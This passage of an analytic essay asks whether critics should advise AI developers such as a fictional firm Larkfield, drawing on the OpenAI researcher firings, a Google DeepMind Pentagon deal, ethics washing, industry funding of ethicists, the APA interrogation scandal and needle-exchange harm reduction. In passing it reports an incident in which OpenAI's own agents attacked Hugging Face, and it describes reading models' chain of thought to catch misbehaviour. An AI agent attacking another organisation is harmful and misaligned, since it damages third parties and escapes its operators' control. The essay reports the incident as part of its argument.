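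Published comments are easier to follow up. If a later version refers to human rights law, as Wimmer and her colleagues recommended, a reader will at least know that the recommendation came first. Anthropic could still have got the idea from its own lawyers, so the match would be evidence of influence, not proof.

A dispute about a law Anthropic wanted shows that publicity can make a difference. Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that the company circulated privately in 2026. The bill would have let the government halt the training of a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary convinced a court in Washington that the risk was imminent, and any order would have expired after 45 days. It would also have stopped states from requiring developers to publish safety plans or report incidents. Wiblin understands why Anthropic wouldn't want to give a hostile administration wide powers over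 it, but he thinks the obvious answer is to leave some power with the states.

After the draft leaked, critics attacked it, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws. According to Wiblin, Anthropic was prepared to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but not halt a model. Anthropic probably would not have promised the rewrite so soon without the complaints. The critics could identify what they had won because everyone could read the original, but Feld's confidentiality agreement might prevent anyone from identifying what changed from Larkfield's draft.

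### The dismissals at OpenAI

As safety researchers at OpenAI, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had far more access than an outside reviewer, but their only real power was to persuade their superiors. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face and argued for giving METR more access. Balesni was trying to preserve the chain of thought, the notes that current models write while they work through a problem. People can read these notes to catch a model misbehaving, and he wanted companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Wang had signed an open letter calling for slower AI development.

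On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of the model's reasoning. OpenAI began investigating the leak. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's reporting, security staff asked the three to unlock their phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the app Signal. A week later OpenAI fired all three.

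OpenAI says the researchers it dismissed broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its statement of 9 October, which The Indian Express (2026) prints in full, the company says the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It also refers to a serious breach of trust beyond anything the researchers described in their open letter, but doesn't explain what it was, saying that it generally keeps such matters private.

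The researchers give a different account. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI fired him for the way he communicated with it, without putting anything in writing. Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed the company's secrets from it first. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, reported by Financial Express, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked, and she reported her mistake immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Wall Street Journal that the access itself wasn't a problem. All three deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

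Wiblin thinks the reasons the researchers were given look like pretexts, but some evidence favors OpenAI. On 10 September Balesni posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. According to The Standard, Korbak posted the next day that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he could say so. Neither lost his job that week, so public criticism alone probably wasn't the reason. But their safety work also involved talking to outsiders about how OpenAI's models reason, which is close to what OpenAI most wants to keep secret. OpenAI could honestly believe it was punishing a breach of confidentiality while also getting rid of people whose safety work required such conversations. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the alleged breach was.

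Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* includes a reaction that credits the three with central roles in the METR inquiry and the campaign to keep models' reasoning readable. OpenAI says it still supports that campaign. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*, the three had feared that their dismissal would become an excuse to end outside audits. It hasn't so far, and OpenAI signed its agreements with four assessors in November. After such a public disaster, OpenAI would probably have brought in investigators whoever its contact was, but the terms might have been narrower if nobody inside had argued for broader ones.

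The dismissals may still make outside advice less useful. Korbak says former colleagues tell him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. On 31 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep the pause on OpenAI's models in place until independent oversight exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The employee who wrote to Feld could lose his job over a careless message, while she has little to lose. She should find out what he is allowed to discuss before she asks him anything substantive.

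### Turner and the Pentagon deal

Alex Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, with no authority over its contracts. He first objected to Google selling cloud computing to the US Department of Homeland Security. Then in 2026 the Pentagon started pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Turner wanted Google to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, which he thought it had already promised to do.

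He had some grounds for this. In 2018 DeepMind pledged to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Its chief executive Demis Hassabis and Jeff Dean also signed the pledge. Google's principles that year ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed both prohibitions from its principles in February 2025.

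According to Turner's account in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he wrote a 25-page alternative proposal for Google to offer the Pentagon, with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Experts in military and surveillance law praised it. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Some fairly junior people reviewed it, but the senior staff never replied. A few weeks later, Google signed a deal that reportedly has even fewer restrictions than OpenAI's. Turner learned of it from a Signal group, and he left Google on 9 June.

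Turner also tried to get more powerful people to act. Dean joined a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms. Turner wanted Dean to threaten to resign, and guesses that Dean never did, because he thinks a threat would have won at least some binding limits in the contract. That is a weak inference, since Google might have ignored the threat, and Turner hasn't said that he has seen the contract.

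Google defended dropping the old prohibitions in the post announcing the change, which Hassabis wrote with another Google executive, James Manyika. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Hassabis later said that the company's principles had not changed. Their argument about democracies is serious, and many people who dislike autonomous weapons would accept some version of it. But it is an argument for working with the military, which a company could do while still insisting on limits like those in Turner's proposal. It also doesn't explain how someone who signed the 2018 pledge can keep it while his company sells AI without such limits.

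Google would almost certainly have signed much the same contract if Turner had written nothing. He concludes that people should stop believing "a seat at the table works". He asks when employees with ethical concerns could win a binding provision if they couldn't win even one on such a clear question.

Researchers could perhaps persuade a company when it has less to lose. By Turner's account, the government retaliated against Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms by labelling it a supply chain risk, which hurt its business. Turner was asking Google to risk the same treatment. His failure is good evidence that a well-made proposal won't persuade a company to accept that sort of loss, but not that Google would ignore his criticism of a badly designed safety test.

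### The successes nobody hears about

These cases are a badly biased sample and may make advising look more hopeless than it is. Failures are more likely to become public because people who resign in protest usually want others to know why, while advisers whose suggestions a company quietly adopts usually have confidentiality agreements and no reason to complain.

An invented example shows how much uneven publicity can distort estimates of how often advice works. Suppose a hundred outsiders privately advise AI developers, who take the advice in forty cases and reject it in sixty. If 5% of the successes and 30% of the failures become public, the public hears of two successes and eighteen failures. It concludes that advice works one time in ten, when it works four times in ten.

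The bias can run the other way. Companies like to show that they listen, so they may publicise small concessions and credit advisers with decisions that management had already made. Failures can also stay hidden for years. The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that staff raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board before ChatGPT came out in 2022, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI replies that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. Most of those warnings would have remained private if federal agents hadn't arrested an OpenAI engineer in October and charged him with hiding a recording device in a conference room.

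Nobody can estimate how often advice works by counting the known cases, so it is safer to compare how one company treated different requests. Axon, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave way where they lost little and resisted where they would have lost money or control. Axon gave up facial recognition when its board objected, but bypassed the same board over a drone its chief executive wanted. OpenAI fixed gaps in its monitoring system but did not let investigators examine the causes of the attack or the quality of its remedies. Anthropic offered to let states regulate evaluators but not to let them stop a model.

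Axon and OpenAI are partial exceptions. Axon paused its drone during a public outcry, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run, at considerable cost, after its own agents had attacked another company. In these cases, private advice alone never stopped something that a company's leaders badly wanted to do, though it may have done so somewhere without outsiders hearing of it. None of the advisers had the power to say no, so their record is not evidence of how a board with a veto would do.

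In the example with her admiring colleague, Feld had a 40% chance that Larkfield would accept her correction. That guess seems reasonable, and may even be too low, for a definition that Larkfield's staff would probably like to get right. But it is almost certainly much too high for a proposal to give an outside body a veto over the document.

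## Does advising a developer make it look legitimate?

Larkfield would gain from Feld's review even if it ignored every comment. It could tell people that a philosopher who thinks the company should never have existed had read the document before publication. If people trusted Larkfield more as a result, Feld would have helped it keep a position she thinks it has no right to.

### Five ways it could happen

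People who warn about this often run several worries together. A review could raise Larkfield's perceived legitimacy in at least five ways:

- Feld's name may look like approval. Most people who see it in the acknowledgements won't know what she wrote or which of her comments Larkfield rejected.
- Larkfield may look open-minded because it invited a critic, even if everyone knows she disapproves of it.
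- Her involvement may reassure people the company needs. A talented graduate with doubts about Larkfield might take a job there, or a hospital might buy its model.
- Lawmakers may conclude that Larkfield supervises itself well enough, and drop a bill that would have put someone else in charge.
- Feld's own questions may narrow. After several drafts she may be asking how Larkfield should word its document, and no longer asking whether a private company should be writing it.

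No single precaution deals with all of these. If Feld keeps her name out, nobody can mistake her involvement for approval, but Larkfield can still tell a Senate committee that it consulted its critics. Anonymity also doesn't protect her own questions, which could narrow even if nobody else heard of the review. If she instead criticizes Larkfield in public, the harsher she is, the more tolerant it looks for having invited her.

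Critics often call this ethics washing, which means using the appearance of ethical scrutiny to deflect criticism or regulation. Ben Green, introducing the essay collection *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), writes that a company doing this has made no commitment to behave ethically. The Oxford philosopher Edward Harcourt, in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, compares it to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor. Google's short-lived council drew this criticism, according to *How Can We Know if You Are Serious?*.

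But a developer can gain legitimacy without any dishonesty. Larkfield's staff might sincerely want Feld's corrections and adopt every one. In *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics*, Belshaw calls Anthropic's document thoughtful but fears, much as the law professor Abiri does, that "it works well enough to make us complacent" about who should be writing such things. He expects other companies to publish their own versions, until it seems normal for private firms to set the rules. So good advice could do more than bad advice to legitimise a developer.

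### The AI ethicist's dilemma

Henrik Skaug Sætra, Mark Coeckelbergh and John Danaher named this dilemma in *The AI Ethicist's Dilemma* (2021). An ethicist faces it when the best way to publicise a problem also makes that problem harder to solve. For example, someone who writes a book about the dangers of Amazon will sell more copies by linking to Amazon, but Amazon then earns money and collects data from the readers she sends.

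Like its 2023 sequel, *The AI Ethicist's Dirty Hands Problem*, the article offers two strategies, working inside the system or outside it. An insider is close to decision-makers, and she could try to act as a "parasite" who takes what she can from the company and gives nothing back. An outsider looks for allies among voters, regulators and campaigners. She is free to propose bigger changes, but the companies may ignore her and, according to the sequel, people may come to see her as a crank.

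Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher then ask what three moral theories recommend:

- Virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do, tells her to practise what she preaches. A privacy campaigner who spends all day on Twitter looks like a hypocrite, and people stop listening to her.
- Consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, could justify using a company's power against it. But she also has to count the ways she makes the company richer, its products more attractive and its power less questionable, and these may outlast whatever she gains.
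- Deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, asks whether everyone could follow her rule. The sequel says that if everyone allies with the big technology companies, the companies gain power and legitimacy, and the ethical problems remain.

None of the three rules out inside work completely, so both articles recommend combining inside and outside work, with more weight on outside work. One reason is that they expect insiders to spend their time on fairly minor problems and technical details. This fits the record of AI companies quite well, since those are the requests that companies have been most willing to grant.

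The argument about what would happen if everyone followed the same rule is weaker. Immanuel Kant, who devised the test, applied it to the rule a person is really acting on, and "ally with the company" isn't Feld's rule. Hers might be "correct dangerous mistakes when a developer asks, don't let it use my name, and keep campaigning for outside control." If every critic did that, developers would have safer documents and many public opponents, which is roughly what Feld wants. If every critic refused, only admirers would review developers' documents.

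Feld can't settle the matter by describing her rule favourably, because almost anyone can pass the test with a rule full of convenient exceptions. She would have to ask what she would do if Larkfield insisted on naming her, or if her campaigning started to lose her invitations. If she would give way each time, her real rule is much closer to "ally with the company" than she thinks. Even her better rule has a flaw when everyone follows it, because Larkfield could truthfully announce that thirty unnamed critics had reviewed its document.

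In a later article written alone, *To Post or Not to Post*, Sætra (2025) distinguishes ethicists who describe a technology's effects, those who also judge them, and those who also act on their judgements. His example is the social network X. He calls himself a hypocrite for staying on it until mid-2024, years after he had written about the dilemma. He is less sure about what others should do than he was in the earlier articles. He says that whether to engage with a company or abandon it is an empirical question without a definite answer, so people have to act on their best guess. He also notes that critics give up well-paid work, and suggests that researchers with secure jobs should take the lead and shield junior ones.

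*To Post or Not to Post* also claims that nobody can impose on an ethicist an obligation to act; she has to recognise it for herself. That seems too lenient. The paper relies on Kutz's account of complicity, but Kutz holds the Dresden airman accountable even if the airman feels no responsibility. An adviser who has legitimised a harmful company bears some responsibility whether or not she agrees.

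### Company money and AI ethics

Feld can turn down Larkfield's $4,000, but many people in her field have accepted money from technology companies at some point. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) tried to count them in *The Grey Hoodie Project*. They listed the 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and looked for published evidence that each had received money from, or worked for, any of fourteen companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They counted a professor as working on AI ethics if she had published at least one paper on it between January 2015 and April 2020.

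| | Tie | No tie | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct funding, all professors | 77 | 72 | 118 |
| Direct funding, AI professors | 48 | 35 | 52 |
| Direct funding, AI ethics professors | 19 | 14 | 16 |
| Any tie, including student funding and past jobs, AI ethics professors | 32 | 1 | 16 |

Abdalla and Abdalla report that 58% of the AI ethics professors had received direct funding and 97% had some financial tie. Both figures leave out professors whose funding or ties are unknown. If they are included, the share with direct funding could be from 39% to 71%, and the share with any tie from 65% to 98%. The 97% is probably too high, because one old internship counts as a tie, while a professor counts as having none only if her whole career is on record. Abdalla and Abdalla also found that ten of seventeen opinion pieces on AI and society in the journals *Nature* and *Science* had at least one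 author with a financial tie.

These large numbers don't prove that the money distorted anyone's work. AI professors in general were just as likely to have direct funding (48 of 83, also 58%), so there is no sign that the companies singled out ethicists. Companies may also fund researchers who already agree with them or who are well known. Gebru was on Google's payroll when she wrote the paper that Google tried to stop. Mohamed Abdalla once interned at Google, so he has a tie by his own wider measure. He and his co-author say they can't show that the companies intend to influence academics, and they don't question individual researchers' integrity. They think money and long exposure to a company's perspective can affect well-meaning people.

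They draw a comparison with the tobacco industry, where lawsuits eventually forced companies to release internal documents. The industry's research council spent most of its money on work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, and lawyers often chose the projects. In a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools the council had funded. Much of that research was good, but its findings hardly mattered for the jury's purposes. The list helped the industry because it showed that respectable institutions had taken the money.

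There seems to be no newer count of AI ethics professors, but there are counts in neighbouring fields. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) finds that half the social media research in top journals has industry ties that its authors could have disclosed but mostly didn't. Research with such ties was less likely to focus on the effects of platform-wide features. This is the best available evidence that industry ties narrow researchers' questions, although it could also mean that people who study those features avoid the companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) covers almost 50,000 papers and finds that the share funded by large technology companies is falling at the top conferences, while their influence on other papers is growing.

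Policymakers may not know about researchers' ties to developers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that an article advising governments on AI didn't disclose the business affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. One was a vice president at Meta. A reader who assumed all seventeen were independent academics would have given the article more weight than it deserved, even if its arguments were good.

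### Does outside scrutiny win people over?

No published experiment seems to test whether an ethics board or a named outside expert makes people trust an AI company more. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes studies of algorithm audits and certification labels, but these are rather different from crediting a philosopher for advice.

*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* comes closer. It reports an experiment in which people judged descriptions of AI companies that differed in five respects, including transparency and reliability. Participants thought better of companies that explained their technology clearly, sought and used public feedback, or followed outside standards. So Larkfield would probably gain from being seen to consult people, at least if the public believed it had listened. According to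 *Trust in AI* (2024), people may trust a company less if they think it is only pretending to listen. None of this shows what happens when the person consulted is an opponent.

There is better evidence about regulation, though it comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019) told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary efforts to limit their environmental damage. Fairly modest efforts reduced all three groups' support for strict laws, but only when nearly every company in the industry took part.

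If the same is true of AI, Feld's review of one company's document is unlikely to prevent a law from passing. The danger arises when every leading developer has a document like Larkfield's and a list of distinguished reviewers. Each reviewer could then correctly say that she contributed very little to that result.

### The psychologists and the interrogators

In one case from American psychology, officials relied on experts' approval. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, military psychologists advised interrogators at Guantánamo Bay, and two psychologists working for the CIA designed an interrogation programme that included waterboarding. In 2005 the American Psychological Association, the country's main professional body for psychologists, set up a task force to decide whether its members could ethically help with interrogations.

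The task force met for one weekend in June. Six of its nine voting members had military or intelligence ties. It concluded that psychologists could advise interrogators as long as they took no part in torture and reported any they discovered. Stephen Behnke, the APA's ethics director, defended the policy by arguing that psychologists helped to keep interrogations safe, legal, ethical and effective. A trained observer could notice an interrogator drifting towards abuse and step in. If psychologists left, the interrogations would continue and the detainees would lose that protection.

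Feld's reason for reviewing the draft was very similar, and it had some basis. In 2002 Michael Gelles, a psychologist with the Navy's criminal investigators, objected to brutal interrogation methods at Guantánamo and helped persuade the Navy's top lawyer to oppose them. But an Army psychologist at the same base had helped write a memo proposing harsh methods, so having a psychologist present protected detainees only if that psychologist was willing to object.

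US officials made use of psychologists' involvement in interrogations. Justice Department lawyers cited medical and psychological monitoring as a reason to think the CIA's methods would not amount to torture. In 2006, after the American Psychiatric Association had told psychiatrists not to participate directly in interrogations, the Pentagon said it would prefer to use psychologists, whose association allowed them to participate.

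In 2014, after a journalist's book described the APA's links with security officials, the association hired the lawyer David Hoffman to investigate. His report of July 2015 found that Behnke and other APA officials had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the ethical guidelines no more restrictive than the department's existing rules. Their main motive was to win favour with the department, a major employer of psychologists, but they also wanted good publicity. Hoffman thought they had strong reasons to suspect that abuse was continuing and had deliberately avoided finding out, though he didn't find that they knew. Behnke and several former military psychologists rejected his findings and sued for defamation in 2017. By then, the APA's council had barred psychologists from national security interrogations, with only one vote against.

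The comparison with Feld is imperfect. The APA could tell a whole profession what was ethical, and she can't give Larkfield permission to do anything. Reviewing a document is also very different from helping to interrogate a prisoner. But the APA's officials claimed that psychologists protected detainees without seriously checking whether they did, while their association benefited from the claim. Feld would be making the same mistake if she kept telling people that her reviews made Larkfield safer without ever asking what it had done with them.

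The task force also included dissenters, but its members had agreed to keep their discussions confidential, so for about a year the public saw a report that nobody on the task force seemed to oppose. One of the dissenters, Jean Maria Arrigo, later criticised the task force's work in public and released its emails.

### Dissent, silence and deserved credit

An adviser who states her objections sooner may be able to keep people from taking her involvement as support. Feld could publish a short statement that she reviewed the draft, that she thinks Larkfield has no right to build such models, and that her advice doesn't change this. Nobody who read it could mistake her for a supporter. Carlsmith did something similar when he wrote about his doubts before joining Anthropic.

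But many people who see the acknowledgements will never see the statement. The statement would also help Larkfield look open to criticism, unless Feld used it to attack the idea that inviting critics is a substitute for regulation. There is some evidence that such attacks work. In *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, a survey experiment with 2,112 Swiss voters, accusing firms of faking their concern for the environment made people less confident that industry could regulate itself. It is less clear whether such accusations also make people demand new laws.

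Declining to advise a developer can also make it look legitimate if the refusal is private. If Feld declines in a private email, Larkfield publishes its document with her colleague's name on it, and the public may assume that philosophers have no objection. Silence is weaker evidence of consent than a name in the acknowledgements, because most people say nothing about most companies. But a critic can't claim to have withheld legitimacy from Larkfield if nobody knows she refused.

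Feld might also reply that some of the credit would be deserved. If she fixes the definition and Larkfield trains its model on the corrected text, the document is safer than it was, and people who think so aren't being misled. Refusing to let a company take credit for real improvements would give it less reason to make them. Harcourt is right that ethicists needn't always oppose AI. A critic who calls every improvement ethics washing will soon be unable to tell a company that listens from one that doesn't.

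This reply is convincing about safety but not about legitimacy. A careful document is evidence that Larkfield's staff are competent and perhaps that they mean well, but not that they have the right to risk other people's lives. An armed group doesn't gain the right to run a town by keeping its water supply working. Larkfield could honestly tell people that Feld made its document safer, but it would mislead them if it let them think she had accepted its right to release the model.

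## Is advising a developer a form of harm reduction?

Feld might want to make Larkfield's model less dangerous without accepting that Larkfield has a right to release one. People who give clean needles to heroin users are in a similar position. Most of them would probably rather nobody injected heroin, but they help people do it with less risk of disease. If reviewing Larkfield's draft is the same sort of work, Feld has a respectable precedent backed by about forty years of evidence.

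### Clean needles

American drug policy has mostly tried to get fewer people to take drugs. RAND's *The Psychology of Harm Reduction* (1997) describes a movement that began in the 1980s and tried to reduce the damage directly, through needle exchanges, lessons in safer use and treatment instead of prison. The National Academies' *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter on tobacco policy, defines the approach as assuming that the unwanted behaviour may continue and aiming to lower the total damage, including any that results from its continuing. A programme with that aim can still fail, so someone has to check its results.

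A needle exchange gives sterile syringes to people who inject drugs and usually collects their used ones. HIV spreads among these people mainly through shared needles, so someone who has a clean needle every time can keep injecting heroin with a much lower risk of infection. Clients can still die of an overdose, and the staff accept that this may happen the same night they give someone a syringe.

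The evidence on HIV is fairly good. *Impact of harm minimization interventions on reducing blood-borne infection transmission* (Tonin, Alves da Costa and Fernandez-Llimos, 2024) brings together 33 reviews of programmes for people who inject drugs. It concludes that needle exchange probably cuts the risk of HIV or hepatitis C by 10–40% and the sharing of equipment by about half. Needle exchange seems to work better alongside methadone or another heroin substitute. But most of the reviews were of low quality, and many of the underlying studies compared people who chose to use an exchange with people who didn't. One review pooled twelve studies and found that HIV transmission was about a third lower among exchange users, though the margin of error just included no effect. In the better studies alone, transmission was 58% lower.

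The Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association's *Syringe Services Programs Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a higher estimate, a 50% cut in new HIV and hepatitis C infections. That is probably too optimistic for hepatitis C. County Health Rankings' *Syringe services programs* calls the evidence on HIV strong but lists a reduction in hepatitis C only as a potential benefit. Researchers forecast that Philadelphia would have had 15,248 HIV diagnoses linked to injecting between 1993 and 2002 if it had not allowed exchanges. The actual number was 4,656, according to a summary from the Washington State Department of Health. The forecast may be too high, since other things also changed in those years, but the gap is very large.

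Most of the evidence is against opponents' long-held fear that free needles would encourage people to inject, though the fear isn't absurd. Mackey, Beech and Williams (2023), in *Effectiveness of Syringe Services Programs*, reviewed one randomised trial and fifteen other studies and found no apparent increase in how often people injected, but they didn't examine drug use as a whole. People who commented on their draft pointed to a 2022 study by the economist Analisa Packham, who concluded that needle exchanges do little to prevent overdoses and may make opioid misuse worse. Mackey and her colleagues replied that Packham's study, and other researchers' response to it, showed how misreading data can lead to unjustified conclusions.

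Needle exchange is therefore defensible on four conditions, which it seems to meet:

- People would inject anyway.
- Each injection becomes less dangerous.
- Injecting doesn't grow enough to cancel the gain.
- The staff can help without approving of heroin.

Onlookers may still see advising a developer as approval. The National Academies classify needle exchange as symbolic approval of injecting, and report that the US Congress held to its view that exchanges "send the wrong signal" whatever the research found. The studies are a good answer to the worry that the signal leads more people to inject, but not to an objection to the signal itself.

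### Who is in danger, and who gets the help

Reviewing the draft would resemble harm reduction in several ways. Larkfield will almost certainly release its model whether or not Feld reviews the draft, and her correction would make the model less dangerous. She can also help without approving of the company.

The comparison to harm reduction works less well when we consider who gets the help. A needle exchange helps the person who faces most of the danger. He knows roughly what heroin might do to him, and he can stay away if he thinks free needles would tempt him. Feld would be helping the company that creates the danger, and most of the people in danger will never hear of her.

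That doesn't rule her out. Some Scottish pubs tried serving drinks in glasses that crumbled when they broke, so that drunken fights would cause fewer serious injuries. A publican could protect people from attackers this way without approving of fighting. Feld's correction is more like the pub glass than the needle, because it protects people from an executive who might misuse the model. But a person who injects drugs can decide for himself whether the remaining risk is worth taking, while Larkfield makes that decision for everyone.

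Total harm can also fall while some of it shifts from one group to another. Airbags reduced American road deaths by 14% to 26%, according to a 1993 study that the National Academies cite. Fewer drivers and passengers died, but more pedestrians and cyclists did, perhaps because drivers who felt safer drove less carefully. Most people would still keep airbags, but this pattern should be more worrying to someone who objects to Larkfield because it endangers people without their consent. If Lind's work protected paying customers but led to extra sales that increased the danger to everyone else, it would worsen the wrong she objects to, even if total harm fell.

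Larkfield can also advertise that experts have made its model safer, whereas a heroin dealer doesn't advertise that his customers have clean needles. Tobacco companies similarly promoted filter and low-tar cigarettes as safer. These cigarettes led more people to smoke, and on average to smoke more each day. The National Academies say that the companies' false messages about the cigarettes' benefits made people who work on tobacco control suspicious of later products.

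Harm reduction also accepts the institution as it is. Feld's correction would leave Larkfield's executives in charge of the document, whereas an outside veto would be a reform. Harm reduction and reform can go together, much as many needle exchanges also help clients who want to stop using drugs find treatment. Drug Policy Facts' *Syringe Service Programs Are Proven And Effective Community-Based Programs* quotes the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as saying that new clients are five times more likely than other users to enter treatment and about three times more likely to stop using drugs. Part of that difference may arise because people who are ready to quit are more likely to visit an exchange.

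An adviser has less reason to expect this from a developer. Many heroin users want to stop, and treatment helps them do so. Larkfield's executives may not want an outside veto, and correcting their draft gives them no new reason to want one.

### How much growth cancels the gain

The total harm from an activity is the average harm per use multiplied by the number of uses. Suppose advice cuts the harm per use by a fraction r and, by making the product more attractive, raises the number of uses by a fraction g. The new total is (1 − r)(1 + g) times the old one, so total harm falls only if

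(1 − r)(1 + g) < 1

which is the same as saying that g must be smaller than r ÷ (1 − r). With a 20% cut in harm per use and 25% more use, the new total is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, exactly what it was before.

| Cut in harm per use (r) | Growth in use that cancels it (g) |
|---|---|
| 2% | About 2% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |

If needle exchange makes each injection 40% less likely to pass on HIV, injecting would have to rise by two-thirds to cancel the benefit, and no study suggests a rise close to that. Many improvements to an AI model will reduce harm by much less, so a smaller increase in use could cancel them.

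In the formula, r is the share of all the harm that the adviser prevents, not just the share of the kind the adviser works on. If accidents cause half the harm from Larkfield's model and Lind prevents 40% of them, r is 20%. The formula also counts only growth that the advice causes. If Larkfield's customers would have doubled next year without Lind, only the 5% who signed up because the model had become more reliable count against her.

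An adviser can take some comfort from the history of safety measures. The National Academies report that people usually respond to safer conditions by taking slightly more risk, which reduces the benefit without eliminating it. They also report that later research refuted the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 argument that drivers of safer cars became so much less careful that the gains disappeared. People don't seem to change their behaviour in response to safety measures they hardly notice. But these studies mostly examined how people behave once something is safer. They provide much less evidence about a company that can use the improvement to win customers and spend the money on a more powerful product.

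Feld's correction has a clear advantage here because it will attract hardly any customers, so g is close to zero unless Larkfield advertises her involvement. With g that low, even a 2% cut in harm per use would lower total harm. Lind could prevent ten times as much harm per use and still leave the public worse off if the work attracted enough customers.

### A harm that happens only once

The formula assumes that harm accumulates with use, as infections do. This fits wrong medical answers or buggy code fairly well, but it fits less well with Feld's fear that an executive could seize control of the model, since that would need to happen only once.

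Suppose Larkfield will release ten more models, each with a 2% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, so that the chance of at least one is about 18%. Lind's advice cuts the risk from each model to 1.6%, but the extra revenue pays for thirteen models instead of ten, and the overall chance rises to about 19%. The arithmetic is much the same as before, with models in place of uses. It assumes that the later models are no more dangerous than the earlier ones, which favors Lind's case, since Larkfield would presumably spend the money on making them more capable.

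The bigger difference is that the effects of advising a developer are harder to measure than those of a needle exchange. A city can count infections, compare itself with other cities, and close an exchange that isn't working. Nobody can repeat a catastrophe to find out whether the advice helped, and ten years without one would be weak evidence that it did. The National Academies suggest holding harm reduction to a higher standard of proof where failure would be widespread and hard to reverse, and taking one step at a time while monitoring the results closely.

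That seems right for Lind, whose advice could increase the danger, but it is a poor reason for Feld to keep quiet. Leaving the gap in Larkfield's document could also have irreversible results, and closing it is unlikely to make anything worse.

### The tobacco company's foundation

Tobacco is the closest precedent for a distrusted industry asking its opponents to help reduce harm. Abdalla and Abdalla recount an earlier offer of cooperation from the industry. In 1954, American cigarette companies ran a full-page statement in more than 400 newspapers promising to work closely with people who protected public health, while privately accepting the research that linked smoking to lung cancer.

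In September 2017 Philip Morris International, the maker of Marlboro, launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The company pledged it $80 million a year for twelve years, according to *Heated tobacco products*, an article critical of the industry. The Foundation's first president, Derek Yach, had helped lead the World Health Organization's work on the international tobacco treaty. The Foundation said it wanted to end smoking and described itself as independent of anyone's control or influence (Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*).

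The Foundation's defenders had a serious case. About a billion people smoked, and many had tried to quit and failed. Most of the damage comes from smoke, so a smoker who switches completely to e-cigarettes is very probably better off. In one article, researchers funded by the Foundation blamed high smoking rates partly on public health workers neglecting adult smokers. They understood why people were wary of tobacco companies but argued that the companies might play a key part in funding research on quitting and harm reduction. On this view, if Philip Morris was willing to spend nearly a billion dollars on a problem it had helped to cause, refusing the money would hurt smokers more than the company.

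The funding terms weakened this case. Legg, Clift and Gilmore found in *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (2023) that the pledge agreement made the money conditional on work on tobacco harm reduction, as opposed to broader tobacco control. In 2020 the Foundation and the company changed the agreement's description of the Foundation from "free from influence" to "free from improper influence". Over four years, Legg and her colleagues collected more than 700 items about the Foundation's work and found that its research tended to blame individual smokers, recommend industry products and criticise regulation. One journal ran nine articles by the Foundation's staff and grantees without disclosing that two of its editors had financial links to the Foundation. The publisher later attached a warning to all nine.

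Much of this evidence comes from the Foundation's opponents, and a different team might have judged some of the articles more kindly. But the pledge clearly let researchers look for safer ways to take nicotine and left out the taxes and advertising bans that reduce sales. This differs from the usual model of harm reduction, since a needle exchange has no such agreement with heroin dealers.

Most of the field refused to work with the Foundation. In January 2018 the deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada said their schools would not work with it, because they already rejected tobacco money and regarded the Foundation's money as that. A year later Yach invited the WHO's executive board to cooperate. According to *Where There’s Smoke, There’s Fire*, a study of news coverage, 120 organisations and 182 individuals urged the WHO to decline. Its director-general, Tedros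 Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declined and told governments to do the same (*Public health round-up*). *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* attributes this near-total rejection entirely to who funded the Foundation and whom it represented, not to its particular proposals.

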